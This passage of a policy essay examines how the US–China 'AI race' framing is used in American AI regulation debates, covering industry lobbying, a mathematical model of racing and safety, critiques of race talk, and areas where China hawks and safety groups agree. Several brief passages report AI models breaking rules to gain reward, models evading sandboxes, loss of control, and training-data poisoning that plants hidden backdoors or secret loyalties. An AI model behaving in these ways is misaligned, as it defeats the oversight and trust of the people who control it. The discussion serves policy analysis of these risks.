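The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, has made this argument to the public through Facebook ads. It spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 of them between February and June 2024, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. The ads repeatedly claimed that regulating AI would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake America. Costigan's *Why Do We Need AGI?* describes an ad that combined both claims. In it, Edward, who owns a small coffee company in Seattle, says that AI has helped his business and that politicians who create "unnecessary fear" about it will let China leap ahead.

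In May 2025, the group spent a seven-figure sum on a commercial called "Values", which ran on cable, streaming services and social media. Axios (2025) quotes its message that America "can't lose this race to China". The commercial names no bill or particular rule, but the group's policy advice is more specific. Florida Politics reports that the group recommended avoiding burdensome regulation, requiring clear evidence of consumer harm before any antitrust action, and investing urgently in chips, infrastructure and talent.

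Funders of election campaigns also invoke China. When Meta started a national super PAC, a spokesperson told reporters that state proposals "could hurt the U.S. in the AI race with China", according to MediaPost's *Meta Launches National Super PAC To Fight AI Regulation*. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, whose stated mission also mentions China, had spent $23.5 million on dozens of races by June 2026.

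### Winning as market share

Some officials measure victory by market share. According to Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025), Sacks said in July 2025 that America would have won if its companies held about 80% of the world market in five years, and that it would have done something "very, very wrong" if the Chinese company Huawei held that share instead. Two months later Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, said that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring it by the volume of text that models process, although Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) notes that this volume would be hard to measure for Chinese systems.

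In this version, America wins when the world runs on the "American AI stack", meaning the chips, cloud services, models and applications needed to use AI. The reasoning is commercial, since a country that builds data centers around American chips trains its engineers on American software and finds it expensive to switch later. The sales also pay for research into the next generation of products and take revenue from Chinese competitors.

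A government that wants this outcome should let its companies sell widely and soon. Sacks accepted that there were good arguments for keeping the most advanced chips from China. But he wanted American companies to saturate demand everywhere else while they had the market to themselves, according to Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*. Cruz attacked a Biden rule that limited exports of chips and model weights because it "would have handed over key markets to China". OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's tiers and shut China out, but admit many more countries to the top tier.

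In The Fulcrum's *Overbroad AI Export Controls Risk Forfeiting the AI Race*, California attorney Frank Francone applies the case for light regulation to chip sales to China. He supports selling vetted Chinese buyers the H200, which is much less powerful than Nvidia's best chip but, by his figures, six times as powerful as the best chip available in China, because Chinese companies would then have less reason to buy from Huawei. Amodei objects, Axios reports, that American chips help Chinese companies build better models, which then compete for the same customers, and Francone's figure strengthens this objection as well as his own argument.

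Others who describe AI as a race with China want to withhold the technology from it. When FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, publicized a coalition letter to congressional leaders in June, Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute said that America could not win by equipping its adversary. Sobolik and Sacks both want to beat China, but Sobolik would count a large sale to a Chinese laboratory as a loss.

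Defining victory as market share also changes the case against safety rules. Foreign customers care about price, reliability and whether the supplier might cut off access. Chinese companies compete partly by giving away their model weights, and repealing an American testing rule would not change that. American Global Strategies wants a stack that foreign governments find "trusted", and credible tests might help sell one. Long delays or sudden restrictions like those of June 2026 would hurt sales.

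### Free-market objections to the frame

People who favor free markets have reason to be wary of this argument. If the contest with China justifies blocking a state law, it may also justify subsidies, trade bans and government direction of industry. The congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 drew that conclusion.

In his essay, Andreessen says that startups should compete without government assistance, but a few lines later he wants America to use the full power of its companies, scientists and governments "in concert" to achieve global dominance. Jacobs suspects that Andreessen welcomes government involvement as long as it means funding and not regulation. A less hostile reading is that he wants public research and defense contracts without government control over products. Even so, officials who pay for a national effort usually want some say in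 how it runs.

Advocates can argue for light regulation without invoking competition with China. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute after the midterm elections, recommends a light-touch federal law that would address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. *American Exceptionalism Will Win AI*, from the market-oriented American Enterprise Institute, mentions the contest for leadership but credits America's edge to economic freedom, competitive markets and talent. The R Street Institute's testimony to Congress links light regulation to competition with China, offering a "pro-freedom" agenda to beat China with open-source AI, competitive energy markets and preemption.

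Sacks would lose much of his argument if America gained a five-year lead or if China accepted equivalent rules, but the case against regulation on grounds of liberty would still stand. The competitive argument can even allow for a slowdown. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China*, published in September 2026, treats pausing or pacing frontier AI development as a possible policy, provided that America makes a serious effort to secure the same restraint from China.

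American Global Strategies comes close to rejecting the China hawks' version of the competition argument. It complains of "performative anti-China bluster" from people who would rather hinder China than help America succeed, and it suspects that export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful. Yet its own case for deregulation at home depends on the Chinese threat, even though it doesn't want that threat used to justify restricting trade.

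Some Republicans who talk about beating China have also asked for limits on what American companies may sell. At the Hill and Valley Forum in March 2026, where technology executives and lawmakers meet, House Speaker Mike Johnson asked the companies to accept "some minor constraints" and keep American technology out of the hands of rivals. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) also describes a bill from Senator Jim Banks that would make chip companies offer their products to American customers before exporting them.

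The release of Kimi K3 divided people in the same way. Sacks cited it as a reason for fewer rules. But according to the Washington Examiner commentary *China blows past America on AI*, the release also led the White House and Congress to consider banning or severely limiting open-weight models, over Silicon Valley's objections. Andreessen had wanted no regulatory barriers to open-source AI. In September, the conservative columnist Ottero argued in *America Won't Win the AI Race by Closing Itself Off* (2026) that American leadership depends on openness. The America First Policy Institute has moved some way toward state action as well. It warns in *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that the country is unprepared to keep the means of making new biological weapons from its adversaries.

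### The objection from self-interest

Many of the people who make this argument would profit from its success. Andreessen invests in AI companies and, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026) notes, sits on the president's science and technology advisory council. Sacks, also an investor, co-chairs the council. Fortune (2025) observed that Altman had asked for AI regulation many times before OpenAI sought protection from state bills.

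Andreessen has spoken openly about how well the China argument works. In *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'* (Mollman, 2023), he describes two conversations with the same Washington official. In the first, the government dislikes technology companies and wants to damage them. When China comes up, the official wants those companies to succeed. Andreessen therefore knew the argument was useful to him, though this doesn't show that he disbelieved it. He also said he hoped people would start to think beyond their own borders.

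Sacks makes the same accusation against the other side, blaming the demand for controls partly on "companies seeking regulatory capture", or rules that protect them from competitors. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. A large developer can afford such tests more easily than a startup can. If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit both Anthropic's case for regulation and OpenAI's case against state laws.

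A party with a stake in the outcome can still be right. Kimi K3's ranking is the same no matter who cites it, and a state would have trouble enforcing its law in Beijing regardless of Meta's advertising. That stake matters more for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as how many engineers a company must reassign to comply with a rule.

The same people also apply the argument to many kinds of regulation. Eli Clifton, a journalist at Responsible Statecraft, describes how Facebook joined with the weapons industry in American Edge to raise fears of China and Russia while Facebook was fighting antitrust and privacy measures. AI became the group's main subject only later. OpenAI cites China in asking for the freedom to train on copyrighted material, and American Global Strategies cites it in asking for gentler antitrust enforcement. Some of these rules may burden companies heavily and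 others only slightly, and we can't tell which from the existence of a Chinese rival. To show that a testing rule would help China, OpenAI would need to estimate how long the tests would delay its models, but its request for preemption contains no such estimate.

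## The case that safety groups should reject talk of a race

Aschenbrenner and Sacks want different laws, but both assume that America is in a race with China. Other writers, many of them academics who worry about advanced AI, think safety groups should dispute that assumption. They argue that developers who believe they are racing will take fewer precautions, and that telling two countries they are in a race may start one. If they are right, a safety group that invokes China to win a testing rule adds to the danger it wants to reduce.

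### A model of racing and safety

The best-known account of how rivals cut safety is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short mathematical paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

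Enmity is how much a team minds another team winning. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by an amount called the lead. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still finishing first. How safe it can be depends on what the follower would do:

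- If the follower accepts defeat, its expected value is the leader's safety level times (1 − enmity). The leader's AI succeeds with that probability, and the follower values this success at 1 − enmity.
- To win, the follower must make up the lead by taking fewer precautions. Its safety level has to be just below the leader's safety level minus the lead. This is also its chance of success, and so the value it expects from winning.

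The follower is indifferent between losing and winning when

safety − lead = safety × (1 − enmity),

which simplifies to safety = lead ÷ enmity. If the leader took more precautions than this, the follower would gain by undercutting it. The leader therefore stops at that level, or at 1 if the lead is at least as large as the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues state the same result, that the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and the lead divided by the enmity.

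| Enmity | Safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster | Safety with a lead of 0.4 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.5 | 50% |

In the middle row, where the lead is 0.2 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader's safety level is 0.5. The follower's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 if it loses and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it cuts its precautions and wins, so it has no reason to cut them.

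Both sides of the debate can use this formula. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner want a longer lead, which allows more safety in the model. Critics of race talk want less enmity, and halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. But a policy that increases both can reduce safety. Suppose a campaign to beat China lengthens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but doubles the enmity from 0.4 to 0.8. The leader's safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.375. Unless the leader was already completely safe, such a campaign improves safety only if the lead grows by a larger proportion than the enmity.

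The paper assumes every team has the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the follower's. So if America leads, the fear of an American victory among Chinese developers and officials limits how cautious America can be. In the model, angry speeches about Beijing would do harm only if people in China took them as a sign of what America would do after winning. Promises of American "global dominance" would do more harm, and so would Amodei's entente strategy, because it would leave holdouts facing a superior military alliance.

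The number of teams also matters. In a version of the model where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 1, two teams would choose complete safety, while five would each choose a safety level of 0.4. Several American companies are trying to build the most capable AI, and a friendlier relationship with China would not reduce their number.

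The paper's oddest result is that the teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. When enmity is highest, the danger is greatest if everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has reason to take risks. On this account, news that China has nearly caught up is itself a hazard. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they need to agree on restraint.

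The model leaves out a great deal. The paper mentions that the model could have given the teams different enmities, made their knowledge uncertain or let the race unfold over time. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader suggested that Armstrong add a government regulator. Another comment pointed out that some precautions may also make a system work better, so a team would take them even in a race. The model also omits war, theft of AI models and misuse of AI by the winner. It has no scale either, since nobody knows whether a six-month lead corresponds to 0.05 or 0.5.

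The model also takes enmity as given, whether or not it is justified. If a Chinese victory would bring lasting tyranny, as Andreessen and Cruz fear, high enmity reflects the stakes accurately, and some extra risk of disaster might be worth accepting. Critics of race talk therefore need to show either that it exaggerates how bad a Chinese victory would be or that it makes a disaster much more likely.

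### Whether talk can start a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, has made this case for years. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave published *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, which considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. They warned of corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

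His later chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* goes further. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he argues that the idea of America and China racing to dominate the world through AI was "a fiction" at first and largely still is. He reasons that nobody can race alone, and he finds the stronger forms of the story almost only in the West. He thinks there is a race to AGI, but mostly among American companies. He and the independent researcher Kristy Loke made the same argument in The Wire China, writing that these companies use the specter of Chinese AGI as a justification.

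On this view, the fiction is dangerous because acting on it may make it true. If American leaders announce that whoever builds superintelligence first will dominate the world, Chinese leaders, who had other priorities for AI, may conclude that America means to dominate them and start a crash program of their own. Americans would then cite the program as proof that they were right. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the narrative takes hold.

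Critics of the race frame often warn that it could be self-fulfilling. A collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that race talk is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can make itself true. One contributor, Verity Harding, who was DeepMind's first global head of policy, thinks the framing "fosters nationalism" and distracts people from using AI on shared problems, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China isn't a race and wouldn't be worth running if it were.

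Amodei attracts particular criticism because he leads a company known for its concern with safety. Babic and Wong (2026) contrast Anthropic's emphasis on safety at home with the arms-race narrative they say Amodei has stoked abroad. In *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a critic of capitalism and nationalism argues that Amodei's hostility toward China makes a spiraling arms race more likely, the danger he says he wants to avoid.

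Ó hÉigeartaigh also worries that officials understand the stakes so differently. Some think they are competing for permanent superiority over every other country, and others for an important but ordinary technology. He asks whether mutually assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed, could have worked if decision makers had disagreed so widely about what nuclear weapons could do. An official who thinks AI is an ordinary technology may support steps toward a race without realizing how threatening they look to someone who expects superintelligence.

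"Fiction" is too strong a word for the whole rivalry. China's 2017 plan called AI a new focus of international competition, and Chinese companies compete with American ones for customers. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now and want to keep it within safe bounds. But they deny that China's government is racing toward AGI, a position that could become outdated if Beijing changed its policy.

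How much Beijing reacts to words is also uncertain. Chinese leaders probably learn more about American intentions from the chip controls of October 2022 and the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending on data centers than they could from a safety group's press release. If so, a group that stopped saying "race" would do little by itself to calm China. Race talk might still make such measures easier to adopt, however. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that it is an "open secret" in Washington that people can get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Her remark suggests that race talk affects American policy first, and that American policy then affects Chinese policy.

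### Who promoted the story

*When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors dated April 28, 2026, traces the origins of the race story and the history of how technology companies used it. The paper supplies much of the material for an article that one co-author wrote for Transformer, whose editor, Shakeel Hashim, is another co-author. The article follows what executives, investors and advisers said about China from 2017 onward in advertisements, testimony and policy submissions. It relates those statements to the contracts and policies these people wanted, and compares the race story with Chinese policy documents and the views of China specialists.

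In one of the earliest cases, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 proposals for the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in every policy section, from data centers to copyright.

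Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI. His company won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang bought a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

Officials kept talking about a race with China after the Trump administration reversed policy and changed what counted as winning. Under Biden, many officials believed that AGI might arrive soon and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it, so they tried to deny China the necessary chips. Several of Trump's officials rejected that premise. Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and the administration tried to win by selling American technology as widely as possible. This suggests that talk of a race does little to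 determine policy, and that a safety group cannot count on it to lead to testing rather than deregulation.

Some of the people who helped turn rivalry with China into policy were worried about catastrophic risk, which is awkward for the safety camp. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the 2022 chip controls to a small number of officials. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong and his colleagues wrote their model. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022 a general concern with preventing the misuse of advanced AI turned into a focus on China as the actor that might misuse it or reach AGI first.

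Officials adopted the race framing partly out of concern about dangerous AI, and a later administration used it against safety rules. Critics can reasonably treat this as a warning. But deregulators did not need to take the argument from those officials, since Zuckerberg had already used it before the Senate in 2018, four years before the chip controls.

Tracing statements and interests can show who used the story and what they asked for, but not how much they changed officials' minds, because members of Congress and the armed forces had their own reasons to worry about China. A profitable claim can also be true. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports the safety camp, but the article also describes that foundation's part in the Biden policy, so it is not simply an attack on the funder's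 opponents.

### Three dangers of racing

Rendall and colleagues think a race would be a mistake even if both governments wanted one, because America could lose, the race could lead to war, and humanity could lose control of AI.

They say the least about the risk of losing. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. Advocates of racing would answer that a country that stays out is even more likely to be overtaken, so the risk of losing counts against racing only if America's efforts make China try harder.

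They argue that a race could lead to war in several ways. It would speed up military AI and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. It might tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI capabilities are harder to assess than numbers of planes and missiles, so two governments could each believe that they would win a war. A government might also strike first if it feared losing its deterrent because its rival was about to find its submarines or build a perfect missile defense. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is an obvious place for such a war to begin.

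Rendall and colleagues concede that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over what look like harmless data centers. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures would protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. But they reply that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

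Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a new danger and the worst one. Powerful AI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A race would shorten the time available for learning to control such systems, draw money and researchers away from the problem, encourage secrecy, and let the least cautious developer set the pace. Rendall and colleagues point to investigations of the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face as evidence that models already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The incident is evidence about existing systems, while the survey records opinions given well before today's models existed.

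To show how officials might come to accept such a risk, they quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Wang wrote with Hendrycks and Schmidt in the same year as his newspaper advertisement. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. In the racing model, someone who sincerely believed that slogan would have an enmity above 1, because they would consider a rival's victory worse than a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention such enmities but leave them out of their calculations.

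Rendall and colleagues also answer Aschenbrenner, who wanted America to build a lead it could partly "cash in" for extra safety work. They say his plan assumes that China would not attack before America reached superintelligence. It also assumes that America could then pressure Beijing into a safety agreement or disarm it without unacceptable harm, and that the American government would want to use its lead for safety. They find the last assumption doubtful under the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

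Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that might lead America to race for superintelligence also make the race dangerous. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational actors that put their survival first. But if China is rational and believes that America is about to gain such an advantage, it has a strong reason to stop America, by force if necessary. A technology powerful enough to disarm a great power would also be catastrophic if its builders lost control of it, and would threaten liberal democracy in the country that owned it.

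One could answer this argument by claiming that the winner would gain less. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. If it could not, the race is less likely to cause a war, but there is also less to gain by racing. This applies to people who measure victory by market share, as Sacks and Krishnan have done. Losing an export contract is no reason to bomb a data center, so the arguments about war hardly apply to their version of the race. The argument about corner-cutting still applies, because companies competing for customers can also release products before testing them properly.

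Rendall and colleagues recommend that America do more safety research and share the results with China, rather than simply stop and wait, since no government gains when a rival loses control of its AI. They cite the Cold War, when America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing needs no treaty. But they concede that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first, and American research cannot prevent that if a Chinese laboratory declines to use it. Advocates of a secure lead have this case in mind, and answering them depends on whether the two governments could reach an agreement that each could verify.

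### The dispute inside the safety camp

People who fear losing control of AI still disagree about how safety groups should talk about China. In August 2023, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported on competition between the US and China for chips. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher who generally admired the newsletter, wrote to complain about its wording.

Sourbut objected especially to a sentence saying that "China" had tried to preserve its access to chips through smuggling, buying chips just under the legal limit and investing in its own industry. He asked who this "China" was, since smugglers, private companies and government ministries had done different things for different reasons. Nvidia, an American company, had also designed chips to fit the limits so it could keep selling to Chinese customers. He added that Google and Microsoft care more about each other's supply of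 chips than about Alibaba's. He feared that treating all these actors as two national teams would make readers think less clearly and overlook outcomes that benefit both countries. He wanted writers to say whether they meant the Chinese government, Chinese companies or particular people.

Some readers replied that the rivalry was real however the newsletter described it. One pointed out that Washington cares whether Google or Alibaba gets more chips, which is why it has export controls and subsidies. Another observed that American AI companies pay American taxes, obey American law and would be assets to the United States in a conflict. Sourbut agreed that governments had some influence, but argued that they had mostly not steered AI development, apart from coarse interventions in the economy.

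That description was fair in 2023, but it is much less so after the US government's interventions in the summer of 2026. His advice about wording holds up better. "China stole a model" and "a criminal in Shenzhen stole a model" call for different responses, so a group that wants good security rules needs to know which one happened.

Sourbut had criticized careless phrasing by people on his own side. The journalist Garrison Lovely made a harsher charge in the title of a post of November 20, 2024, "China hawks are manufacturing an AI arms race". That same month, the congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues cite Lovely's post where they suggest that some promoters of the story may be deliberately inflating the Chinese threat, though they think others probably believe it.

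The founder of the Center for AI Safety co-wrote the warning about gambling with loss of control, while the center's lobbying arm told the Trump administration that AI policy should rest partly on competitiveness. These positions are consistent if one believes that careful competition can avoid a reckless race. Critics would reply that a congressional office is likely to remember the argument for competing.

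Safety groups also have a tactical reason to keep talking about China. A senator considering a testing rule will want to know how it would affect America's position. If safety groups refuse to discuss this, the senator will hear only from Sacks, OpenAI and the American Edge Project. Americans for Responsible Innovation addressed this question in its July 2026 letter, saying that clear rules would help preserve America's lead.

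But a group can answer the senator without accepting that America must win a race. It could say that a foreign intelligence service might steal an untested model, that much of the pressure on American companies comes from other American companies, or that China would also suffer if an American system escaped control. The warning about theft identifies a specific danger and, unlike "America must beat China," suggests a specific remedy. Supporters of faster releases can use that slogan just as easily as safety groups can.

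The Humans First letter shows that conservatives can ask for strict rules without invoking a race with China. But six days later, Trump still cited the race among his reasons for rejecting a much weaker order.

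## Whether the two camps fear the same things

Americans who invoke China in arguments about AI may fear any of six things: theft of American models, Chinese military use of AI, dependence on Chinese technology, misuse by third parties such as criminals, loss of control over AI systems, and concentrated power at home. An American company could lose control of its own system, or gain too much power from it, without China doing anything.

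### Who holds each fear

People in both camps worry about theft. According to the America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Chinese developers have kept up by stealing and sabotaging American work with help from China's security apparatus. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Kratsios made a similar accusation in an April memo to federal agencies, which described actors using proxy accounts to copy American models. On the safety side, Aschenbrenner wanted laboratories to guard their secrets from China, and Anthropic has asked for limits on distillation.

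Chinese military use of AI mainly worries hawks, though Amodei shares the fear. Yusuf Mahmood, AI policy director at the America First Policy Institute, told the House Select Committee on the CCP in April 2026 that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons powered by Chinese AI. The committee's *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025) reports that its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had already warned the Commerce Department that the threat depended partly on whom China would share its AI with.

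Hawks and deregulators both fear dependence on Chinese AI. Fox News reported that the American Edge Project called Chinese open-source AI a "Trojan horse" for Communist Party values. Safety groups seldom mention this danger. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund does worry about dependence, but on chip factories in Taiwan.

The two camps' fears overlap most on misuse by criminals and terrorists. The Action Fund cites this risk as a reason for developers to know their customers, and the America First Policy Institute cites it as a reason to screen DNA orders. Companies that resist many rules share this fear. Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* describes a letter in which OpenAI, Google, Visa and others warned that within months AI could help attackers strike hospitals and water treatment plants.

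Pause advocates mainly fear loss of control. Other safety groups share this fear but do not always put it in writing. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund leaves it out of its published priorities, although the center's founder had warned about it in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Comparing those priorities with a hawkish think tank's would therefore make the two groups' fears look more alike than they are.

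People in both camps fear concentrated power at home, but they disagree about whose power is the danger. According to Gage's summary, left-wing populists object to who controls AI, not to the technology. The America First Policy Institute warned in its agenda against "authoritarian power consolidation". But in August 2026 the institute also criticized a federal court for setting aside the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. It thought the judge had overlooked the trouble a supplier causes when it keeps control over lawful military uses of its model. Someone who feared a government with unchecked AI would want suppliers to keep that control.

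### Where different fears support the same measure

In this table, "for" means the fear is a reason to support the measure, and "mixed" means the fear gives reasons both to support and to oppose it.

| Measure | Theft | Chinese military use | Dependence on China | Misuse by third parties | Loss of control | Power at home | Overlap between camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model security | For | For | – | For | For | Mixed | Yes |
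| Pre-release testing | – | For | For, if it covers Chinese models | For | For | Mixed | Yes |
| Incident reporting | For | – | – | For | For | For | Yes |
| Chip limits | – | For | Mixed | For | Mixed | – | Yes |
| Limits on Chinese open-weight models | For | – | For | Mixed | Mixed | Against | Partly |
| Preemption | – | For, if it speeds up American firms | For, if it speeds up American firms | Mixed | Against, unless the federal rule is strict | Against | No |
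| Coordinated slowdown | – | Against, unless China verifiably slows too | Against | For | For | Mixed | Slight |

Some of these overlaps are weaker than they appear. On incident reporting, Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, writes that officials discussed getting critical sectors to report attacks carried out with AI. Safety groups also want developers to report failures of their own models. The information-sharing center the administration proposed in 2025 is closer to what safety groups want, since Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* describes it as a channel for incident reports between laboratories and the government.

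Chip export controls have the widest stated support. A coalition letter from FDD Action (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* both urge Congress to tighten them so that China cannot catch up. The Action Fund wants a registry of advanced chips, as well as hardware that disables a chip in an unauthorized country. Inspectors could also use the registry to verify an AI slowdown, a policy few hawks have asked for.

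### Three tests of an overlap

An overlap may reflect a shared threat model or only tactical alignment. To tell which, suppose that one fact changed and consider whether each group would still want the measure:

- China is far behind. A group that loses interest was worried about a close race.
- China adopts the same rule. A group that changes its mind cared about relative advantage more than about the danger itself.
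- The measure slows American firms. A group that withdraws its support values speed more than the protection.

Few groups have answered these questions directly, so the answers below are mostly inferences from their stated reasons.

| Measure | China is far behind | China adopts the same rule | American firms slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model security | Both still want it | Both still want it | Safety groups yes; hawks up to a point |
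| Pre-release testing | Safety groups yes; hawks mainly against misuse | Both still want it | Safety groups yes; hawks divided |
| Incident reporting | Both still want it | Both still want it | Probably both, since reports follow the event |
| Chip limits | Hawks yes; safety groups divided | Hawks yes; safety groups divided | Hawks yes; safety groups mostly yes |
| Limits on Chinese open-weight models | Hawks less; safety groups only as part of wider limits | Hawks yes; safety groups as before | Hawks yes for sensitive uses; safety groups divided |
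| Coordinated slowdown | Pause advocates yes; hawks no | Pause advocates yes; a few hawks yes | Pause advocates yes; most hawks no |

Preemption is missing because the camps do not overlap on it. The evidence on testing includes what people did as well as the reasons they gave. Trump refused even a voluntary order in May to protect America's lead, but by October some Republicans wanted more. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reports that Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Maria Cantwell urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent tests. They wanted the tests to cover models that evade a sandbox, the closed environment where developers try them out.

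### Model security

Securing a model means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from its weights, the methods that produced it and the training process. Andrew Lohn (2026) told the congressional commission on China that spies would want to break into AI companies for two reasons. Anthropic had not released its Mythos model, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do, and the companies held a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities.

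Both camps' reasons for preventing model theft would still hold if China were far behind. A country that trails by three years gains more from a stolen model than one that trails by three months. For a safety group, the thief could just as well be a criminal who would remove the model's safeguards, in which case China's position wouldn't matter.

If Beijing instead required Chinese laboratories to meet the same security standard, that would protect Chinese models from American spies. American laboratories would still need their own defenses as much as before, so neither group would have a reason to change its mind.

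Agreement is least certain on security measures that would slow developers down. A hawk can reason that a month's delay is worthwhile if it prevents a theft that would erase the whole lead, and Aschenbrenner reasoned this way. The America First Policy Institute has been more cautious. *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, by Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood, calls for security standards at frontier companies. But its first proposal, which would slow nobody down, is that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission confirm that developers may share threat intelligence without breaking antitrust law. The institute's support for a compulsory standard that delayed releases is much less certain.

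The two fears also overlap on model security. Crovitz and colleagues worry about poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data so that the model later behaves dangerously when it meets a hidden trigger. They cite an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant such a backdoor in a model with 13 billion parameters, and the case of a lone Western researcher who planted one in DeepSeek's R1 by changing text in public code repositories. They fear that Chinese agents could give an American model secret loyalties. Researchers who fear loss of control worry that ordinary training might produce a model with hidden aims without any sabotage. In both cases someone has to detect what is hidden in the model, and Crovitz and colleagues consider the present methods unreliable. A hawk and a safety researcher could therefore both support funding better methods, regardless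 of what China does.

They would disagree about personnel. Crovitz and colleagues treat Chinese researchers in American laboratories as a security risk because Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with intelligence agencies. By their figures, more than 40% of the top AI researchers at American companies and institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Visa restrictions like those in Humans First's platform would suit Crovitz and colleagues better than the Action Fund's immigration reform.

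Guarding a laboratory also does nothing about a system that its own builders cannot control. A hawk might consider the work finished once no spy could reach the model, but a pause advocate would not. Their agreement on security is limited but real, so it should last even if the race with China changes.

### A coordinated slowdown

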